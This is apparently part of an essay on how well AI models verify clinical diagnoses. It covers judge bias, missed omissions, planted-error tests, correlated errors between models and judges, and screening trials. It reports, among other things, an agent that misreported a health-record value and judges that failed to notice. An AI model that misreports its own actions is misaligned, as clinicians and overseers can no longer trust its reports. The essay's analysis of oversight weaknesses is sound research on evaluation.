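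Using a different model as verifier doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Pakull and colleagues had six judges compare pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, and then swapped the order. The judges reversed their choice in 17–34% of cases, and all six switched to the model's summary more often than to the person's.

### Unsafe and overconfident answers

The most worrying result comes from a test of an AI system that advises on children's care (Gershon et al., 2026, as described by Abou Mrad et al.). Model judges rated safety much as physicians did when they used a graded scale. But when they had to choose pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of 0–11%.

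These two results are compatible because a judge can rank answers sensibly from safe to unsafe and still set the pass mark far too low. If that happened here, a hospital might do better to collect graded scores and set its own threshold using cases that clinicians have already labelled. That would probably help less with dangers the judge fails to detect. Several models combined agreed with the physicians no more closely than the best single judge did.

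Afrasyab's experiment allows a closer look, because two independent clinicians also labelled 50 of the replies. One rejected 24 of them as overconfident and the other rejected 15. The judges' verdicts on the same replies give both sensitivity and false alarms:

| Judge | Flagged, of 24 the stricter clinician rejected | Flagged, of 26 the stricter clinician accepted | Flagged, of 15 the more lenient clinician rejected | Flagged, of 35 the more lenient clinician accepted |
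|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

Grok 4.3, the best judge, caught 15 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician considered overconfident, and GPT-5.5 caught seven. All four judges approved 31 replies, but the same clinician considered eight of those overconfident. Flagging every reply that any judge objected to would have caught 16 of the 24, only one more than Grok 4.3 caught alone.

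The clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies, so some of the judges' apparent misses are matters of opinion. The deletions were also crude, since most cut a word in half and some left the question answerable. But the gap between the judges and the human panel was wider on the replies where Afrasyab judged that clinically relevant information was missing. Such information is also missing at triage, where the breathless man's notes contain no blood count and a careful answer has to allow for that.

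Sensitivity figures are scarce, partly because unsafe answers are rare. In Afrasyab's *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), clinicians rated only about 2–7% of ordinary responses unsafe, too few to measure what the judges missed. Even in a further set of cases chosen because they were likely to go wrong, a majority of the physicians rated the response unsafe in only about six of 66 usable cases, so catching one more would raise a judge's sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

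Human labels also need checking. In one set, a physician labelled 88% of responses unsafe and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them. The same physician labelled 6% unsafe in another set. The study excluded the physician's labels for the first set.

Models are sometimes stricter than clinicians. In the Rwandan study, which used 11 general criteria and no reference answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher scores than the clinicians on eight criteria and GPT-5 gave lower scores on eight. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, matching the clinicians on four, and the best weighted combination of models matched them on five. These models are now old. Williams and colleagues estimate that Claude's ratings cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician's. The saving doesn't help detect demographic bias, because nearly all the models gave perfect marks for avoiding it across some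 3,000 answers, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them.

### What an answer leaves out

Model judges are worse at detecting a missing fact than a false one. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes. In each pair, one note was faithful to the transcript of a consultation, and the other either lacked one fact or contained one that the researchers had added or altered. The judge had the transcript, so it could in principle check everything.

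Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note in a pair lower than the correct one in 79–94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Results were worse when the judge saw one note at a time, as it would in practice. The version that had been best at telling the paired notes apart flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

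Fox and colleagues explain this by noting that the judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to look up. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate. Having the model do the same work in response to a single long instruction caught 36.9%, with a 6.2% false alarm rate. Both methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions.

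The exact rates depend on the model. The original judges ran without extended reasoning. A judge from Google's Gemini family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, without the fact-by-fact procedure, but it was still much better at spotting false statements than omissions.

A judge and a doctor can also agree by accident that an answer is missing something. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study by DeLucia and co-authors in which judges separated complete from incomplete chatbot answers little better than chance. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they rarely named the same omission. Williams and colleagues got a more favourable result, finding that models' scores were closer to clinicians' for omissions than for irrelevant content. Accidental agreement may explain this, because average scores can match even if the judge marks down the wrong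 answers.

Doctors miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and co-authors in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

When a diagnosis is unsafe, the reason is often an omission. A verifier could check "Pulmonary embolism, start blood thinners" against the breathless man's notes and find nothing false, even though nobody has asked about the colour of his stools, which could reveal bleeding. Like the fix by Fox and colleagues, VeriDx's disease profiles, described in the previous section, turn "is anything missing?" into a list of specific things to look for.

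### Errors planted in a text

Researchers can make up for the shortage of errors by planting them. Ben Abacha and co-authors released MEDEC in 2024, a set of medical texts that are either correct or contain one wrong statement, such as the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. The verifier gets only the text, without a reference answer. At the time, doctors still did better at this task than the models. The 300 texts Fox and colleagues used to test a completeness instruction came from MEDEC. Their judge caught 51.3% of those errors at a 10% false alarm rate, a far higher share than it caught of omissions.

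MEDEC pairs each wrong text with a correct version that differs in one sentence. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave models the two texts separately and counted a pair as right only when the model flagged the wrong text and passed the correct one. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Of 15 open-weight models, 13 averaged below 25% across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The best, Qwen3-32B, got 28% of pairs right.

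The comparison with a coin is a little unfair because coin tosses are independent, whereas a model reacts to everything the paired texts have in common and so tends to give both the same verdict. A fairer measure is the share of pairs with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong. This equals sensitivity (the share of wrong texts flagged) minus the false alarm rate (the share of correct texts flagged). By that measure, nearly all the models did slightly better than chance. Qwen3-32B flagged 69% of the wrong texts and 49% of the correct ones. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% and 93%, so its verdicts were practically worthless.

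F1, a popular score, would have hidden this. It combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, so a model that flags every text scores 0.67 if half the texts are wrong. On the MEDEC texts, the three models with the highest F1 were the three worst at telling the twins apart.

When a model flagged both texts in a MEDEC pair as wrong, the evidence it cited from the incorrect text was the sentence with the error about 70% of the time. This suggests that in these cases the models could usually find the statement that the diagnosis or treatment depended on, but could not tell whether it was right. GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model that is now also out of date, did much better and got both texts right in 42% of MEDEC pairs.

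### Errors planted in a calculation

Recent models are far better at checking calculations. Medical physicists calculate how long a radiation beam must run to deliver the prescribed dose, and they check one another's work because one mistake can affect many patients. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave 12 models a worksheet presented as a colleague's, which was either correct or contained one planted error. In a second test, the models saw only the colleague's final result. Both tests included the inputs needed to calculate the answer, but no reference answer.

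| Model | Wrong worksheets flagged | Correct worksheets flagged | Wrong results flagged | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

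GPT-6 Astra flagged all 75 wrong worksheets and accepted 74 of the 75 correct ones. Most of the planted errors were large (85% changed the result by at least 5%), but a simple program that flagged any result outside the usual range caught only 37% of them, with 5% false alarms.

Some models missed a subtler error. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and omitting the correction for this changes the result by only 3.0–6.5%. Nusrat planted this omission in 20 worksheets. The three strongest models tested caught it every time, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the worksheets. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 had applied it in all 20 of its own but accepted six of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

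A model can therefore know the right method and still fail to use it when it checks someone else's answer, which is another reason for a blind check.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 results are wrong. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with more than 100 correct results. In the experiment, it gave a wrong "corrected" value with each of its 16 false alarms on results, so a hospital that let it replace the numbers it flagged would have introduced 16 errors.

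### Errors the verifier cannot see

Catching a wrong dose calculation differs from catching a wrong diagnosis mainly in where the evidence is. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) varied how much information model judges were given. AI agents had looked up test results and ordered drugs in a simulated health record, and Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of their correct runs. Some copies, for instance, lacked the blood test that has to come before a drug order, while the order and the final message stayed the same. Six open-weight models judged the faulty and correct runs. The middle columns show how much more often, in percentage points, they flagged a faulty run than the correct version of the same run.

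| What the judge saw | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the health record's replies | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of all runs and could not tell good runs from bad ones, even when the error had changed the answer, because they had nothing to compare it with. When the same models also saw what the health record had returned, they verified fairly well. Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

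Rules can catch some errors that models miss, if they cover the right steps. The original automatic grader for these tasks accepted all 38 runs that skipped a blood test. Together, the model judges and a rule-based program with the full record caught 97% of the planted errors.

Medical training did not reliably indicate which model to use. MedGemma, a medically trained model, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. But in Zhang and Beheshti's test, MedGemma had done better than the same general model.

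An AI system can also reach an acceptable diagnosis through unacceptable steps. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems that worked through hospital cases step by step. In a sample of runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, found at least one unacceptable decision in 60% of runs, and the study's main judge found one in 68%. The two differed more on potentially unsafe decisions, which GPT-6.1 Sol found in 74.5% of these runs and the main judge in 98%. Even a recent model's count of potentially unsafe decisions therefore depends heavily on its threshold for calling a decision unsafe, and the study left clinicians to determine the final scale of harm.

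The breathless man's case at triage has more in common with Ghafouri's top row than with a physics worksheet. A verifier can detect that a clot doesn't explain everything in his notes, and a stronger model will probably do so more often. But even a stronger model can't recalculate the diagnosis from inputs that nobody has collected, so if a blood count is missing, the most useful thing it can do is recommend one. The newest models earned their near-perfect scores on problems with complete inputs and numerical answers. The judges that missed so many overconfident replies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are a generation older, so their successors may catch more of them.

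## Why two models can make the same mistake

A second model is a good check only if it is right in the cases where the first model is wrong, and you can't tell that from its average accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may fail on different patients, or they may fail on the same patients and name the same wrong disease. When they share an error in this way, their answers match, so nothing prompts anyone to look further.

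### The rate of shared errors

Suppose two models diagnose the same patients blind, and a program flags every case in which their leading diagnoses differ. An error gets past this check only if the first model is wrong, the second is wrong too, and both name the same wrong disease. The rate of shared errors is therefore

P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

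If two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, the second will be wrong in 10% of the cases the first gets wrong. If their wrong answers match one time in three, both will give the same wrong diagnosis in 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.33% of cases, or about three patients in 1,000. If the second model is instead wrong in 50% of the cases the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%, which is nine times as high even though each model is still wrong in 10% of cases.

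| Of 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 30 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The pair of models with overlapping errors agrees more often (in 88% of cases, compared with 81% for the other pair) but flags fewer of the first model's 100 errors (70, compared with 97). A hospital that took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore pick the worse pair.

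All these values are assumptions. One in three is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer if both pick at random among the three wrong options on an exam question. A real diagnosis has far more possible wrong answers, but only a few are plausible.

### Wrong answers to exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the last term of the formula on a large scale. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on the questions both had got wrong. Excluding all other questions keeps accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

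When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

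Models from the same developer matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, the only set for which the researchers knew the architecture. Accuracy mattered more than the developer on Helm. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched an estimated 13.5 points or so more often than two average ones, even if they came from different companies. The difference was about five points on the Hugging Face questions.

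Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, two models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error, which may partly explain why agreement on errors rises with accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the options to compute how likely two models were to give the same answer. They then adjusted the result as Cohen's kappa does, but for the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, so a score of zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. If only the chosen answers are counted, the overlapping pair in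 the table above scores (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.36. Among 130 models, the similarity between models of about the same accuracy from different developers increased with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model's preference for its own answers therefore seems to extend to the answers of models that resemble it. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

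These models are old, but limited evidence suggests that newer ones agree with each other more. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, report an agreement score of 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. Their task was unrelated to medicine, and the score covers all answers, not only errors.

Shared errors can also be rare. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six answers were correct but in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. In at least one of the others, a chemistry problem, all four models made the same modelling assumption and got the same wrong number.

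### What medical cases show

Most of the large measurements of how often models make the same mistake come from general exams and other fields. The medical ones are smaller, and many also use exam questions.

The most informative study is probably *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026). Twelve models judged whether statements were true or false, with one true and one false statement made from each of 4,183 medical exam questions. Two models that are both wrong about a statement must have given the same answer, so the last term of the formula is 1 and only the overlap of errors matters.

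Turkmen and colleagues assumed that each model has an unseen score on each statement, drawn from a bell curve, and errs when the score is low. They then estimated how strongly these scores were correlated. For models from the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, the correlation was about 0.7–0.8. Across families it was about 0.4–0.5. For two models that are each wrong on 20% of statements, those correlations work out as follows:

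| Pair of models | Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes |
|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20% |
| Different families | 38–44% |
| Same family | 56–65% |

Choosing a second model from another family therefore removes roughly half of the excess overlap in errors. That is well worth doing, but the second model still repeats about twice as many of the first model's errors as it would if their errors were unrelated.

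More models help less and less. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, and each model is right with probability *a*, then even the best way of combining an unlimited number of them leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 80% accuracy and the average correlation they measured, 0.55, this limit is about 13%. A hospital could add a hundred such models and still not get below it.

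*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested three newer models on 233 questions and concluded that their patterns of error diverged. That was true of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to miss different questions, but GPT-5.1 appears to have shared most of its errors with each of them. GPT-5.1 got five questions wrong, Claude eight and Gemini nine. The study's significance tests fit those totals only if Claude also missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed, and Gemini also missed four of the five. If the errors were unrelated, GPT-5.1 would have shared about 0.2 errors with each model. With so few errors, a handful of badly written questions could account for the whole overlap.

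Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with scans or X-rays. On 11 of the cases, all seven failed. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option.

Pairs of systems passed or failed together in 74.4% of cases, modestly more than the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. Their wrong answers also matched, which is more worrying because comparing two systems would not have flagged them. The researchers had picked cases that they expected to mislead models, so these results exaggerate how often models fail together in ordinary practice.

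Repeated runs of one model are the extreme case of shared training. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, eight times on each question of a medical exam. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

They also tested whether the agreement would hold when the model saw opposing evidence. The model searched for documents that supported a different answer, then answered again eight times with those documents in view. Depending on the test, 14.0–26.5% of the new answers differed from the original when the original was wrong, compared with only 3.3–5.5% when it was right. New evidence therefore exposes some shared errors, but most of the new answers repeated the original mistake.

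### Agreement among judges

The same problem arises when models judge an answer instead of producing one. If ten judges approve a diagnosis, that looks like ten pieces of evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

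*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

With the same correlation of 0.21, a panel of any size would be no more informative than about five independent judges (1/0.21). Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Model judges may also share a standard that people don't hold. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on questions in Indian languages, many of them about health. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters for the five judges that scored everyday questions.

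| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as strong as people's agreement with each other. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' common view but not to the people's. On the checkable requirements, most of the gap between judges and people disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that agreement between judges is evidence of agreement with people only where someone has tested it against people.

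Some medical decisions have no single right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared how 12 models and 25 physicians made 50 such decisions. Pairs of models chose the same action in 60–92% of cases, and pairs of physicians did so in 38–82%. A hospital that checked such a decision with a second model would seldom find out that many doctors would have decided differently.

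### Where the common errors come from

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned from much the same journals, guidelines and web pages. An error that is common in those sources can end up in every model. *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* found that ChatGPT, made by an American company, and DeepSeek, made by a Chinese one, gave very similar diagnoses of rare bone disorders. It suggests that the likely reason is overlap in the medical text they learned from. The paper calls this consistency reassuring, but also says that a second model may add little.

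The problem is worse if both models come from the same family. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that 27 of 49 healthcare studies used only GPT models as judges (*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*). They warn that a judge that shares the knowledge gaps of the system it checks will approve the resulting errors, and that this cannot be detected from agreement figures.

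Developers also use similar training methods. After a model has learned from text, they usually train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more accurate models to be more similar was stronger in models trained this way, and that a different architecture might not be enough to make models differ. In *CGBENCH*, a test of models on genetics papers, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) found that most pairs of models agreed on 40–60% of answers, while models trained to reason step by step agreed with one another far more. Some of that agreement was probably on correct answers.

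Neither finding proves that training methods cause shared errors, and the effects of training text and training methods are hard to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both made errors in the same places. Possible reasons it lists include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data were not enough to distinguish between them.

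The remaining cause is that the notes may not contain enough information to tell patients apart. Suppose 100 patients have triage notes identical to the breathless man's, and 60 of them have a clot, 10 have a bleeding ulcer and 30 have something else. A reader who sees only the notes will be right most often by naming a clot every time, and will be wrong about 40 patients. A second reader who reasons equally well will also name a clot for those 40. Both conditional terms in the formula are then 100%, and the second reader catches none of the errors, although neither reader has reasoned badly.

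Another reason to expect good models to make similar mistakes is that, as their reasoning improves, their careless errors disappear, leaving only errors in cases where the notes point to the wrong disease.

Choosing a second model from a different supplier helps with the first two causes only as far as the suppliers use different text and methods. It doesn't help with incomplete notes. A doctor's training differs from any model's, but they overlap because she learned from many of the same books and models learn from what doctors write. If she reads only the triage notes, she also lacks the same information as the models, and someone has to obtain it, though it doesn't matter who.

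### Groups that mix doctors and models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the study that the Max Planck Society summarised, provides the best evidence that doctors and models make different errors. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, which also supplied the earlier study of pooled doctors. Physicians had given 40,762 diagnoses of these cases, as single answers or ranked lists. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses per case.

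The researchers pooled the lists using the same rank-based scoring as the study of pooled doctors, but also weighted each source by its accuracy. They learned the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest.

One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. All five models together beat 85% of the doctors, and adding a single doctor still improved their results. Groups of doctors also did better when a good model replaced one of their members.

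The gain came from cases the models had missed. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34–54% of cases. An individual doctor had named it in 30–38% of those missed cases, and groups of five doctors had named it in 55–65%. When both were wrong, a doctor and a model were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong disease first.

The cases that the models missed still tended to be harder for doctors as well. Individual doctors named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30–38% of those the models missed.

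The models in this study are very old, and the doctors helped the best model least, so a doctor would probably add less to a current model. The platform's editors had confirmed that each case contained enough information to support the right diagnosis, so the study excludes errors due to missing notes, which doctors and models would share. Such errors are common in an emergency department, where a doctor who only reads the notes would probably share more of the model's errors than the doctors in this study did.

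A hospital could measure how often its clinicians and a model misdiagnose the same patients. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that clinicians record their diagnoses before seeing the model's, and that the hospital then count how often only the clinician, only the model, or both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall, and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, about half the 1.5% in the example.

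Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if the overlap in errors is more than 1.2 times what unrelated errors would produce, and gather more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. At the error rates in the example, even a pair whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published a count of these shared errors.

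### When accuracy matters more than independence

A second model that makes its errors independently of the first is little help if it is usually wrong. Turkmen and colleagues found this when they chose groups of models for the medical statements. A method that looked mainly for variety picked some weak models, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Taking the five most accurate models gave 17.0%. The best method chose strong models but also considered how their errors were related, and it reached 16.3% with five models. Outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

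A vote has to produce the right answer, but a check that flags disagreement only has to send the case to someone who can find it. In the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so comparing their answers could have exposed most errors.

For a check of this kind, let *c* be the share of the first model's errors on which the verifier is also wrong, and *m* the share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer. The verifier then misses a fraction *c* × *m* of the first model's errors. An accurate verifier catches more of these errors than a more independent one whenever its *c* × *m* is smaller. The verifier's overall error rate matters only through *c*, but it limits how many errors the two models can share, because the verifier can't share more errors than it makes.

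The table compares five hypothetical verifiers of a model that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. It assumes that a doctor's wrong answers match the model's a third of the time, and that another model's match 60% of the time.

| Verifier | Its own errors | Cases where both are wrong | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, unrelated errors | 200 | 20 | 7 | 180 |
| Doctor, some overlap | 200 | 40 | 13 | 160 |
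| Equally good model | 100 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Better model | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Much better model | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The equally good model is a poor substitute for either doctor. The better model misses slightly fewer errors than the doctor whose errors partly overlap with the first model's, and it raises far fewer false alarms. The much better model misses fewer errors than even the fully independent doctor, although all its own errors are on cases the first model also got wrong. So a verifier that rarely errs can be a better check than a weaker one, even if the weaker one's errors are independent of the first model's.

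But a hospital with the much better model would usually want it to answer first. That model would make ten errors in 1,000 cases, and the verifier would need to catch those ten. The older model is wrong on all of them and would miss six. A doctor whose errors were unrelated to the better model's would be wrong on two and miss, on average, fewer than one. She would also raise about 198 false alarms to catch nine errors, so her check would be practical only if the cases she flagged were easy to resolve.

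A verifier cannot reach a 1% error rate in every setting. That rate is plausible for a dose calculation with complete inputs, but for the breathless man and patients like him, the verifier would need a blood count to achieve it.

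## Trials in which software did the second reader's work

Most of the evidence about models that check diagnoses comes from written cases and old records, where the model's output did not affect any patient's care. In a few trials, software did part of a second reader's work, or checked a clinician's, in the care of real patients. The most relevant of these trials were in breast screening in Sweden and primary care in Kenya.

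### Replacing one of two radiologists

Swedish screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, neither sees the other's verdict. If both think the images are normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her, a step called arbitration. A recalled woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy.

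*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading takes a second specialist's time for every woman screened, and more than 99% of them don't have cancer. Two readers can also miss signs of cancer. In about 20–30% of interval cancers (those that doctors diagnose between screenings), the previous mammogram looks highly suspicious in hindsight.

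Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested whether software could replace one of the two radiologists. In their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program called Insight MMG independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at the Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to the discussion. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

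| Who did the first reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 |
| The software alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 269 |

One radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more. The software replaced the second radiologist's blind first reading. Radiologists still made every recall decision, and could see the software's scores and markings when they did.

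The software flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged (269 − 250), but using it in place of the second radiologist meant missing eight that only the second radiologist had flagged (269 − 261). The software missed 23 of the 269 cancers, and the first radiologist caught 15 of those. The pair did well partly because the radiologist and the software often missed different cancers.

Between them, the three readers flagged 6,002 women, about 22 for each cancer found, so most flags were false alarms. After discussion, radiologists recalled 1,716 of the women, and 414 had a biopsy. Two radiologists could dismiss most of the flags by looking at the images again. A hospital could hardly run a diagnostic check with 22 flags per error if each flag needed a long work-up.

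ScreenTrustCAD can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because only women whom a reader had flagged could go on to further tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later found, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the software had flagged them than if a radiologist had. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that AI replaced one radiologist in routine use in 2023. Compared with the period before, readers flagged more women, recalled fewer and found more cancers.

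### Deciding who needs a second radiologist

In MASAI, the other large Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues instead used software to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth fell at each level. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious spots. The second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is usual in that region.

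For roughly nine women in ten, the software replaced the second radiologist but did not give its own blind verdict. It also helped the remaining radiologist by marking mammograms, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking them. A radiologist read every mammogram, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

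Lång and colleagues reported results for the first 80,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed all of the more than 105,000 women in the trial to count interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figure for cancers found in the whole trial comes from a separate analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*

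| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,000 women** | | |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Whole trial** | | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

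The number of readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2, counting those at consensus meetings.

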